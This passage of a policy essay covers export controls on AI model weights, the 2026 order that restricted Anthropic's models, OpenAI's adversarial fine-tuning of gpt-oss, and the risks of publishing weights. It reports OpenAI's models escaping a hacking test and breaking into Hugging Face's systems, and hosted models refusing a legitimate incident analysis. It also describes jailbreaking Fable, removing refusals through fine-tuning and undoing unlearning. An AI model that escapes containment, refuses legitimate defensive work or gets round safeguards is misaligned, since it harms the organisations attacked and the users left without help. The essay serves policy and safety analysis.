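The rule exempted all published weights. BIS justified the controls as necessary for national security and foreign policy, but it judged that, for the time being, the economic and social benefits of open weights outweighed the risks. The rule also exempted any closed model trained with less computation than the most heavily trained open-weight model. A foreign buyer who was refused one of these closed models could have downloaded a stronger open-weight model instead.

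A developer could therefore raise the threshold for everyone by publishing a model's weights. If someone had released the weights of a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, the control would immediately have stopped covering closed models trained with fewer operations. A company building a closed model on those weights could also have added about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, 10% of the original training, without a licence. That allowance is more than any Chinese model had used in its entire training by October 2026.

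The number of operations used in training is a crude measure of a model's danger. Dangerous specialist models can fall far below the threshold, and better data can make one model much more capable than another trained with the same amount of computation. But a developer can usually estimate the number before training starts, whereas there was no agreed test of how dangerous a finished model was.

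Companies had 120 days to comply. On 13 May 2025, just before that period ended, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, which it said stifled American innovation, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* recounts. BIS stopped enforcing the control, but the entry stayed in the regulations until a new rule on chips removed it on 19 November 2026, according to Holland & Knight. Many accounts nonetheless treat the control as having ended on the day of the announcement. Commerce used other powers to restrict Anthropic's models in June 2026.

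### The order to Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the main requirement, a licence for any export or transfer of either model to any destination, or to any "foreign person" wherever located. The requirement covered foreign nationals in the United States who were not permanent residents, including some of Anthropic's staff.

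BIS calls this an "is informed" letter, which lets officials privately tell one company that it now needs a licence for something other companies may still export freely. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

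Lutnick cited two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. Section 744.22 of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with military intelligence services in particular countries, such as China and Russia. The second ground might justify keeping the models from buyers in China or from a front company elsewhere, but it hardly justifies an order that also keeps them from every hospital in Canada.

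The letter did not specify the danger. It followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable to identify software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic was defending its own product, but anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the comparison. If Anthropic is right, attackers could get the same help from a Chinese model as they could from Fable with this technique.

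Officials may also have worried that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might distil it. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a report of this from a single source, but Anthropic says the government never raised the issue.

On 26 June Lutnick exempted Mythos for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Fable, the version with more safeguards, stayed restricted. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned on 1 July. By then Anthropic had added a filter that it says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. It also promised the government early access to future models and a share of its computing power for testing and research.

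### Is using a model an export?

Exporting usually means sending something abroad, such as by shipping a chip or emailing a design. Showing the design to a foreign engineer in California also counts. The regulations call this a "deemed export" because they treat the knowledge as having gone to the engineer's home country. When someone in Toronto asks Fable a question, the weights stay on Anthropic's servers and only the answer crosses the border.

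BIS had previously treated this kind of use as a service outside its control. The law firm Mayer Brown, writing in Mondaq, cites three opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 in which BIS advised that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. All three were still on the bureau's website. Congress was also considering a Remote Access Security Act that would give BIS power over remote use, which suggests that BIS did not already have it.

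The Harvard Law Review essay concentrates on the word "release". A deemed export requires the release of technology to a foreigner, and BIS explained in 2016 that potential access does not count. Commerce could argue that distillation makes access to a model almost as good as release, and the campaigns that Anthropic has alleged show that this is a serious argument. But the regulations exclude object code, the form of a program that machines run, from deemed exports, even though a patient engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. If the possibility of reconstructing source code does not make sharing object code a release, the possibility of distillation probably does not make giving access to a model a release either.

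This comparison helps mainly with foreigners inside the United States, because sending object code abroad is still an export. For users abroad, a simpler objection is that Anthropic sent them neither code nor weights.

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested a narrower theory, that a single model answer could be controlled technology if it contained information needed to build a controlled item. Instructions for making a restricted chip might qualify. This theory fits the regulations better, but it would justify controlling only certain answers, and Lutnick restricted two entire models.

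Other objections concern the way Commerce acted. Four members of Congress from both parties asked whether the department had carried out the consultation and public notice that the 2018 act requires for emerging technology, and whether unrestricted open-weight models had the same capability (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee there had been no interagency review and that none was required. Hoefer worries that a series of individual letters can become a general policy that no one has proposed or commented on.

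At the G7 summit in June, President Macron of France warned that an American ability to "turn off the switch" would hurt American AI companies as well as the economies that depend on them, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. A foreign company that takes this warning seriously has a reason to prefer weights it can download, many of which are Chinese.

On 23 June a customer of Anthropic, Legion LegalTech, sued to overturn the order, arguing partly that Commerce had exceeded its powers. The 2018 act exempts Commerce's decisions from the usual court review of government agencies, so a challenger has to show that the department exceeded its powers or breached the Constitution. Commerce withdrew the order a week later, so a court may never need to decide whether access is an export.

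### After publication

A single letter to one company cut off Fable users worldwide within hours. A letter could not have done the same to GLM-5.2, whose weights Z.ai published four days later. According to an essay in Lawfare, it is a fallacy that denying models to rivals keeps the United States ahead. That may go too far, since GLM-5.2 was some months behind and was not an equal replacement for Fable. Still, users who lost Fable could get a strong model that Washington could not withdraw.

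Export controls work by making someone ask for permission. While the weights are private, the developer or whoever else holds them has to ask. Once the weights are published, a Russian bank can download the file or get a copy from someone else without asking, so officials have no chance to refuse.

American law largely accepts this. Under section 734.7 of the export regulations, technology and software that are available to the public without restrictions on further distribution count as "published" and are not subject to the regulations. Restrictions that depend on the recipient, such as the Entity List, therefore do not apply either, so an American developer can publish weights knowing that a listed institute will download them.

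Blocking sanctions are also hard to apply to a download because it involves no contact with the blocked developer. The statute behind most American sanctions also protects "informational materials", a protection the export control act lacks. The exemption for published technology comes from the Commerce Department's own regulations, and the department has already made exceptions to it. Some published encryption software is still controlled, as are files that are ready to make a gun on a 3D printer, even after they are posted online.

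Commerce could write an exception for the weights of dangerous models, similar to the rule on designs for printed guns. This would create a legal basis for prosecuting people who passed the weights on, but it would not remove existing copies. Designs for printed guns still circulate despite the rule.

A refusal is most likely to work before the first upload, when only the developer and its partners have the weights. It is unclear whether Commerce could stop an upload under the present rules. Private weights are subject to the regulations, so officials could send a developer the same kind of letter they sent Anthropic, but the developer could reply that publishing the weights would take them outside the regulations.

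Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but argues that export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right "chokepoints". For very large models, hardware is an obvious candidate. Kimi K3 needs dozens of AI chips, and a government can refuse to license their export even though it cannot recall the weights.

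Control over hardware matters less as models get smaller. At four bits per weight, LLaMA-13B takes up 6.5 gigabytes, and an ordinary gaming computer can run it.

Companies that host open models can also refuse customers, and the US government can tell American hosts whom to refuse. Those customers might go to a Russian or Chinese host instead, as Yandex's customers already do.

Skilled help may be easier to restrict than published weights. American rules require Americans to get a licence to support military intelligence organisations in China, Russia and some other countries, even if no controlled item changes hands. An engineer from California who helped a PLA intelligence unit fine-tune Qwen without a licence could break the law, even though the unit had downloaded Qwen freely. Controls at any of these points could make a published model harder to use, but they would not recover the weights.

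### The Tornado Cash ruling

An American appeals court has considered whether the government can block a program that nobody controls. Tornado Cash is a set of programs on Ethereum, a public record of transactions that thousands of computers maintain. Users paid cryptocurrency into a shared pool and later withdrew the same amount to a new address, so observers could not easily tell whose money had gone where. In August 2022 the Treasury put Tornado Cash under blocking sanctions, partly because North Korean hackers had laundered more than $455 million through it, and six users sued.

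On 26 November 2024, in Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury, the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit ruled that the Treasury had no authority to block Tornado Cash's central programs. The sanctions statute allows the government to block only property in which a foreigner has an interest. The court reasoned that property must be something a person can own, and that an owner can exclude others from it. Nobody could exclude anyone from these programs, because their makers had permanently given up the ability to alter or remove them in 2020. The North Korean hackers could keep using them even after the Treasury had blocked them.

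The Treasury had also argued that the programs were contracts or services, which its regulations count as property. The judges replied that a contract needs at least two parties, and that the programs were tools someone might use to provide a service. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its list in March 2025.

This reasoning applies only partly to published weights. It fits the model in general, which anyone may copy, much better than it fits any particular copy. Z.ai cannot stop anyone from running GLM-5.2, just as the makers of Tornado Cash could not stop the North Koreans from using it. But the Tornado Cash programs run on a network that no one person controls, while copies of a model are separate files on separate machines. If Sberbank kept a copy of GigaChat on a rented server in Virginia, it could delete the copy or deny others access to it, so that copy still looks like ordinary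 property.

The licence may also matter. A developer that publishes weights under the MIT licence keeps almost no right to exclude others from using them, but Meta's Llama terms prohibited military use. If copyright or some other right protects weights, a court might therefore conclude that Meta still had a property interest in the weights it had published.

The ruling binds federal courts only in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. It interprets the sanctions statute and does not limit what Commerce can do, because export controls apply to software and technology whether or not anyone owns them.

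The ruling also does not protect the people who made the code. In August 2025 a jury convicted Roman Storm, one of the makers of Tornado Cash, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on the charge of conspiring to violate sanctions. The ruling gives an American who downloads GigaChat a somewhat better legal argument, but hiring Sberbank to adapt the model is still illegal.

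### Free speech and a licence to publish

A government that wants to act before model weights are uploaded has to require developers to get permission to publish them. This raises a constitutional problem in the United States, where courts are especially suspicious of "prior restraint", a requirement to get official approval before speaking.

The closest precedents concern encryption. During the 1990s the government restricted exports of strong encryption and investigated the developer of PGP, a free program for encrypting messages. According to Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic’s model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026), the policy failed because the methods became freely available around the world. A provider can still cut off access to a hosted model, but published weights spread much as PGP did.

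Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student when the dispute began, challenged the rule that he needed a licence to publish an encryption program. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing. In Junger v. Daley, another appeals court ruled in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

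Weights are a harder case than source code, because a programmer can read source code and learn how its author solved a problem, but nobody can read a trillion numbers that way. Defenders of open weights can answer that researchers study weights with other tools and publish them as part of their scientific results. Even so, a government may have more freedom to regulate what a program does than what it expresses. In 2001 a third appeals court relied on roughly this distinction when it upheld a ban on posting a program that broke DVD copy protection. The same distinction could support a control on a model that helps people build weapons, if the government had evidence about what that model could do.

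Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should have First Amendment protections anyway. One example of such protections comes from Freedman v. Maryland, a 1965 film censorship case in which the Supreme Court required censors to decide quickly, get a court's approval for any lasting ban, and prove that the film was unprotected. Under similar rules, a developer of open weights would know the government's reasons and could contest them. However, officials might have only weeks to prove that a new model was dangerous, and some dangers may take longer to find.

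The June order had none of these protections. It concerned access rather than publication, but a similar letter to a developer of open weights would be much easier to challenge in court.

Z.ai and Sberbank cannot invoke the First Amendment for what they publish abroad. Americans who want to download their models have a better claim, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1965 that Americans have a right to receive political publications from communist countries. A court would still have to decide whether model weights are similar enough to such publications for that right to cover them.

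Opponents of a ban on Chinese open models also doubt that officials could define what it covered. Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* gives the examples of a Chinese model improved by an American start-up and a derivative later hosted in Europe. It favours prosecuting harmful conduct instead. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* agrees that a ban is a terrible idea but sees no reason to exempt open models from duties to reduce risk. A duty to test a model before release would probably be easier to defend in court than a licence requirement, since a developer that had done the tests could publish. But it would do less to stop a developer from publishing despite bad results.

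### The position in December 2026

Now that 4E091 is gone, no entry on the US export control list specifically covers the weights of advanced AI models. Only the basic export rules apply to weights that remain private.

Commerce withdrew its order to Anthropic but did not give up the theory behind it, so it could still send a similar letter to another company. The administration also has a voluntary framework for reviewing new models before release, but has not published it. Conner (2026) writes in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders do not know which models the framework covers. The threatened sanctions on Chinese developers and the bill on model theft, H.R. 8283, address copying through distillation and would not make it illegal to download weights.

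China's draft controls take nearly the opposite approach to the June order, since they would restrict exports of weights but not hosted access. Shivam reports in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that public consultation on the draft ran until 15 November.

Chinese officials also have to decide what counts as an export. ChinaTalk lists several triggers for interim registration, such as selling technology abroad or passing control of it to a foreign owner. These do not clearly include uploading weights for free, though the ministry may add other triggers. If the final rules do cover uploads, officials will be able to refuse permission while the developer still has the only copies.

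## How OpenAI tested gpt-oss before publishing it

Nobody can recall published weights, so the most important checks come before the upload. OpenAI set the first detailed precedent for these with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two open-weight models it released in August 2025. Before the release, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could, then compared the result with other models. Russian businesses now use gpt-oss through Yandex's cloud.

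### Design and results

Developers had usually tested open-weight models by counting how often they refused harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, object that this tests only the model as released, and an attacker can train it further. So they trained gpt-oss further themselves, as an attacker might, in biology and cybersecurity. They left out AI self-improvement, the third danger OpenAI tracks, because gpt-oss was not close to the company's threshold for it.

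The researchers first rewarded the model for answering unsafe requests, which cut refusals to nearly zero without reducing its general ability. They then used reinforcement learning to improve it in each field, with the same software OpenAI uses to train its reasoning models. They trained the biology version on specialist questions, giving it a web browser, and the cyber version on 264 hacking puzzles. They kept the professional-level puzzles for the final test.

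OpenAI compared the biology version of gpt-oss with its closed model o3 and three open-weight rivals: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four further tests.

| Biology test | What it measures | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against open-weight rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Practical knowledge that is rarely written down | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
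| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in laboratory instructions | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about biological threats | Worse | Level with all three, within the margin of error |
| TroubleshootingBench | Working out why an experiment failed | Worse | Clearly better |
| SecureBio's four tests, on average | Knowledge of pathogens and laboratory methods | Similar | About 3–5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser |

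On ProtocolQA, the model scored below the experts' 54%, even after extra training on that skill. It beat the experts' score of roughly 20% on long-answer questions about biological threats. Part of its gain over the released version came from removing refusals, since the released version declined to answer and scored zero.

Fine-tuning achieved much less in cybersecurity. It raised the score on professional hacking puzzles slightly, but within the margin of error, and o3 still scored higher. In five simulated computer networks, no model completed any task without hints. The fine-tuned model misjudged time limits, struggled with its tools and abandoned promising approaches too early. More hacking practice does little to fix these general weaknesses. Removing refusals didn't help either, because the original gpt-oss never refused the hacking tasks.

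### From the scores to the release

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company asked whether an attacker could fine-tune gpt-oss to the level OpenAI calls "High" in biology or cybersecurity, and whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. A model is High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

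OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High, and the fine-tuned gpt-oss was weaker than o3 overall. Its Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss was below High too. On most biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues thought the release might add a little biological capability without advancing the frontier much, and they say these findings contributed to the decision to publish.

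If anything, the comparison made gpt-oss's capabilities look newer than they were, because the researchers did not fine-tune the other open-weight models. Those models would probably have scored higher after the same fine-tuning.

OpenAI's conclusion that the fine-tuned gpt-oss was below High is harder to check. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method under a nondisclosure agreement and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI says it adopted nine (METR, 2025). When METR asked for clear criteria for High, OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but did not share them. METR also notes that o3 had beaten the expert scores on every one of OpenAI's four biology tests except ProtocolQA. Much of the case for placing o3 below High therefore seems to have depended on that test. By July 2025 OpenAI was already treating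 another of its products, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. The fine-tuned gpt-oss may have been below the threshold, but probably not far below it.

METR's review covered only the method. It did not consider whether OpenAI should publish the model.

### Who the attacker is

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had strong machine-learning skills, could gather specialist data and could spend millions of dollars on computing, but could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. Few criminals have such resources, and a large state has far more.

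OpenAI's High threshold for biology concerns help given to novices, so the test assumes that an expert retrains the model and a novice uses it. The test therefore provides little evidence of how much gpt-oss would help trained scientists in a state weapons programme.

Many developers are vaguer about their attackers. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, examined the safety policies of twelve developers and found undefined labels such as "low-skilled" and "well-resourced". Zhang proposes describing each attacker by six attributes, most with five levels. The table applies them to a sanctioned state's weapons or hacking programme and to a criminal group short of money. The choice of levels is a judgement, and Zhang's own criminal example is better equipped than the group in the table, with $50,000 to $1 million.

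| Attribute | State programme | Criminal group |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication: skill in running and changing AI models | Level 4 of 5: retrains the weights | Level 2: runs a downloaded model |
| Domain knowledge: expertise the actor has without AI | Level 4 of 5: experienced specialists | Level 2: knows the basics and can follow instructions |
| Organisation | Level 5 of 5: an institution with over 100 people | Level 2: about 4–12 people with an informal leader |
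| Infrastructure: equipment the actor can already use | Level 3 of 4: its own laboratories and servers | Level 1: public tools and rented computers |
| Money: what the actor can still buy | Level 5 of 5: over $10 million | Level 2: $1,000–50,000 |
| Time | Level 5 of 5: over six months | Level 2: a day to a week |

Separating infrastructure from money is useful when an actor is under sanctions. A programme with $50 million may be unable to order advanced chips, or may have to pay a smuggler's price for them, so it can do less than its budget would otherwise allow. Zhang also warns that little evidence supports the top level of the money scale, which groups a rich sect with a nuclear state.

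A test for the criminal group should measure how well the model makes up for the group's missing knowledge in a few sessions on cheap machines. The smaller gpt-oss-20b may matter more to such a group, but Wallace and colleagues concentrated on the larger model because it was more capable. A trial with novices would also be better evidence than exam scores. Zhang cites one from March 2026 in which novices with access to leading AI models answered biosecurity questions about four times as accurately as novices with only an internet search.

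The group can make up for some of its lack of technical skill by using other people's work. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for anyone to download. A group with $5,000 could then start with a variant that cost someone else millions, so its profile should include what others are likely to give it.

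For the state programme, testers should give specialists the model for months and let them fine-tune it on non-public data. They should then measure how much time or money the specialists save compared with working without it. A knowledge exam is a poor substitute because the specialists may already know the answers.

Money and time also determine how many attempts a test should allow. Wallace and colleagues estimated the share of hacking puzzles the model would solve within k attempts with the formula

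share solved = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance of success on one attempt, and α describes how independent the attempts are. At an α of 1 they are fully independent, while a lower α means that the model tends to repeat its mistakes. With p at 5% and α at 1, five attempts solve about 23% of puzzles and 100 attempts solve 99%. With α at 0.5, the figures are 11% and 40%. A test that allows five attempts can therefore badly underestimate an attacker who can make 100.

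The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to solve 75% of the professional puzzles. Someone searching published code for flaws could make that many attempts unnoticed, but repeated attempts on a company's live systems might well raise an alarm. The number of attempts an attacker can make therefore depends on the target as well as the attacker's budget.

### Marginal risk

The comparison with open-weight rivals tested marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing models and tools. This is a reasonable measure because, if anyone can download an equally dangerous model, withholding another prevents little harm and deprives honest users of its benefits. The comparison does not measure how soon a particular adversary could find a substitute.

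The weakness appears when each release becomes the baseline for the next. Suppose developers may publish any model that scores at most 3 points above the best open-weight model on a dangerous skill, and the best one now scores 40. If each release uses the full allowance, then

score after n releases = 40 + 3n

After five releases the score is 55, which on ProtocolQA would be above the experts' 54%, even though every release passed the test. The five releases might also come from five companies, each of which could truthfully say it had changed very little.

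Wallace and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend judging a model's absolute risk too. OpenAI did so for gpt-oss by asking whether it reached the High threshold. But because the company hasn't published its criteria, outsiders can check how big a step the release was but not how close it came to that threshold.

Another solution would be to compare every release with what the public could do on a fixed date, such as 1 January 2025, so that small increases in capability would be counted cumulatively. Eventually, though, the rule would forbid models that add nothing to what people can already download, and developers would have to withhold them from honest users for no immediate gain in safety.

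In July 2026 the American company Thinking Machines published two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. Its paper *A Safe Path to Open Weights* concludes that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond what existing open-weight models posed. Those existing models were about a year newer than the ones OpenAI had used for comparison, and considerably stronger, so the same conclusion could permit a more dangerous model in 2026 than in 2025. Thinking Machines itself does not consider it enough that a model doesn't advance the frontier. It also asked whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of customising it, would make harmful skills easier to use.

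### Whether safeguards survive fine-tuning

Attackers can remove a model's refusals, which makes them less protective. Researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive fine-tuning, and to make models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge. The inventors often report that these defences withstand thousands of training examples or more. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) finds that even the best last only several hundred steps of fine-tuning when other researchers attack them. Tse and colleagues cite a case in which ten unrelated training examples restored supposedly forgotten knowledge.

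Even a defence that withstood thousands of training steps might do little to stop an attacker. Casper and colleagues note that an attack of that length may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Finding good training data might be harder, but they consider it unclear how much that would slow an attacker.

Removing dangerous material from the data before the original training is more promising, because an attacker would then have to supply the knowledge the model never learned. In one experiment that Casper and colleagues describe, filtering made a model much more resistant to later fine-tuning and used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train it. Filtering seems to work best when it removes a whole technical field, and less well for narrow topics or tendencies such as rudeness.

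OpenAI's own results with filtering were less encouraging. It removed some hazardous material from the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved the amount it used from several biology datasets. The model still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model whose data OpenAI had not reduced in this way. A lot of biology remained in the gpt-oss data, so this result does not show that stricter filtering would fail. However, Casper and colleagues report that even a model trained without material on biological threats could answer questions about them when given a suitable text to read, which an attacker can supply without any fine-tuning.

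In August 2026, Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* still treated it as an open question whether filtering reduces how much a model helps attackers after fine-tuning.

### What other developers have done

Few developers followed OpenAI's example at first. Casper and colleagues examined the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded language model families released in 2025. Six mentioned choosing training data with safety in mind, but only gpt-oss came with published tests of harmful fine-tuning. The reports for Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5 did not mention any, though the companies may have run tests without reporting them.

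Thinking Machines followed part of OpenAI's precedent by fine-tuning Inkling to comply with harmful requests, and found that the resulting variants remained comparable to existing open-weight models. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before release, including FAR.AI for weapons and hacking and Apollo Research for deception and sabotage. However, the fine-tuning Thinking Machines describes only removed refusals, whereas OpenAI also trained gpt-oss to become better at biology and hacking. The Inkling test is therefore weaker evidence about what an attacker with money and specialist data could do.

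The most detailed framework for open-weight releases is by Z.ai, a company on the US Entity List, and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, who published it in November 2026. In it, Tse and colleagues recommend harmful fine-tuning as a necessary test before release, then sort models into three zones. Developers may publish a green model in full if its likely modified versions are also acceptable. They must restrict a yellow model's release or make it gradual, and they should not publish a red model.

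Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages in August. Selected security partners tested the model first, wider hosted access followed, and Z.ai published the weights last. A staged release gives defenders time to repair flaws the model can find, but any systems they haven't repaired when the weights become public lose that protection.

Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can compound across releases, and they advise developers to review the trend regularly. They partly undercut this advice by recommending lighter checks for models well below the closed frontier, which keeps rising. A model that would have needed intensive testing in 2025 could qualify for lighter checks in 2027 without being any safer. Their limits on unacceptable outcomes should catch the worst cases, but they leave the decision on whether a model has crossed a limit to overall judgement, which is about as hard for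 outsiders to check as OpenAI's High threshold.

According to Tse and colleagues, European Union rules require developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to evaluate them and run adversarial tests, even if the weights are open. But in 2025 Özcan and colleagues found no common standard for when developers should publish weights, so one company could publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. In July 2026 Anthropic called for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and said it was not advocating a ban on open-weight models as a category.

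### After the weights are public

A test before release can only include the data, tools and attackers that its designers think of and are able to imitate. Wallace and colleagues thought that restoring the filtered documents and continuing the original training might increase the model's dangerous knowledge, but they did not try it. Their hacking puzzles included no real, previously unknown software flaws, though a state hacking agency would have its own collection of them.

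Better training data also becomes easier to produce. OpenAI used o3 to write some of the biology examples for its test. An attacker today could use a newer open-weight model such as Kimi K3 to write similar ones, although someone with the hardware to run K3 might have little reason to use gpt-oss.

New tools can make an old model more capable without changing its weights. OpenAI's researchers gave gpt-oss a browser and a command line but did not test systems in which several copies divide up a long task. They cite other work in which such systems performed better.

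The person who retrains the model may also have more money than the developer assumed, or may intend no harm. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains a model extensively for its own research and then publishes the new weights. Other people could build on the start-up's work to cause harm, but OpenAI's test did not cover this case.

Tse and colleagues recommend retesting a model after any material change to its data, training or tools. A developer can do this for its own next version, but it may never hear about a variant made by someone else. If a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, their framework relies on other parties to respond, such as hosting sites that restrict downloads and defenders who repair vulnerable systems.

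## Whom withholding weights delays

A developer that considers a model too dangerous to publish can keep the weights private, but other developers will probably release something similar before long. Opponents of withholding cite this and add that a well-funded state or criminal group need not wait for a release, because it can distil a hosted model, buy access through a third country or pay an insider. A hospital, or a volunteer who maintains a widely used program, will do none of these. Withholding weights may therefore delay the people who would use the model for defence more than the people the developer is worried about.

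Governments seem to accept that withholding weights only delays the spread of AI capabilities. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks with AI. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, infers that the agencies no longer believe anyone can restrict these capabilities to benign users. But the developer needs to know how long the delay is, and the warning would make sense whether it was a month or a year.

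Adversaries clearly have some other channels. There is good evidence that they distil models and buy through third countries, but none that anyone has stolen a leading model's weights.

The best example of a defender without access is Hugging Face. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test of their hacking skills, run with reduced safeguards, and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading hosted models, which refused because the requests contained real attack code. The company then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and worked through more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours instead of days, according to *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026).

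Published weights did help there. However, the hosted models' safeguards caused the problem, and a provider could also solve it by exempting verified emergency teams. Hugging Face also had a substitute immediately, because Z.ai had published GLM-5.2 the month before. The case shows that defenders benefit from having some capable open model, but it doesn't show that they need the weights of the best one.

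### Waiting for a substitute

In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) turns the argument into a mathematical model with three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies, look for a substitute if they cannot get the original, as do defenders, who are spread over many organisations. Casual misusers take whatever is easy to get.

In the model, each group waits a random time for a substitute that is good enough for the task. The chance of finding one in the next month is the same however long the group has already waited. If a group finds substitutes at a rate of λ a year, its chance of having one after t years is

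P = 1 − e^(−λt)

and its average wait is 1/λ years. A group with several independent channels uses whichever delivers first, so their rates add:

λ = λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃ + …

Commey sets the rate at 0.95 a year for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, so the average waits for a substitute are about 1.05 and 1.43 years. These rates are illustrative assumptions, and nobody has measured the real ones. After one year, 61% of adversaries and 50% of defenders have a substitute. Publishing the weights at the start would have given the model to all of them. If the model is worth one unit of capability to each group, publication adds the following:

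| Group | Rate per year | Share with a substitute after one year | Capability that publication adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 61% | 0.39 |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 50% | 0.50 |
| Casual misusers | About 0 | About 0% | Almost 1 |

According to Commey's Proposition 2, publishing a model's weights helps defenders more than sophisticated adversaries because fewer defenders would have found a substitute anyway. This depends on the model being about equally useful to both. In the paper's baseline, the model is worth 1.10 units to adversaries and 0.95 to defenders. That narrows the gap between their gains, to 0.43 for adversaries and 0.47 for defenders. If the model were over 28% more useful to adversaries than to defenders, adversaries would gain more from publication.

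Casual misusers gain the most from released weights, and withholding weights delays them more effectively than any other group. People who argue that withholding delays the wrong people usually have states and defenders in mind and leave out casual misusers.

The same arithmetic gives the effect of closing a single channel. Suppose a government shuts down the resellers of hosted access, which lowers the adversaries' rate by 0.10. Their share with a substitute after one year falls from 61% to 57%, and their average wait grows by about six weeks. The effect is small because every other channel stays open. If the government instead stops a foreign developer from publishing, and that channel added 0.10 to both groups' rates, the defenders' share falls from 50% to 45%, a slightly larger drop than the adversaries'.

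A snapshot after one year does not show how long each group has had the capability. Proposition 1 therefore adds up the time, with later years counting for less:

A = λ / [ρ(λ + ρ)]

Here ρ is the discount rate, which Commey sets at 0.35, so a year of access counts for about 30% less if it comes a year later. Under withholding, adversaries get 2.09 discounted years of access and defenders get 1.90, compared with 2.86 for anyone who has the model from the start. Adversaries get more discounted access than defenders whenever they gain access at a higher rate.

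That result follows from the assumptions, so it is not evidence that real adversaries are faster. If the rates were 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, publication would add 0.82 units to adversaries and only 0.22 to defenders.

### Four ways to release a model

Even if publication adds more capability to defenders, it may still do more harm than good. An attacker may do more damage with one unit than a defender can prevent with another, and nobody can recall the weights. Proposition 3 takes these costs into account in a simple case where harm grows in proportion to the adversaries' capability. Publication looks better the faster adversaries find substitutes, since it then gives them less that they would not have had. There can be a threshold rate above which publishing is the better choice:

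λ* = ρ × θ / (1 − θ)

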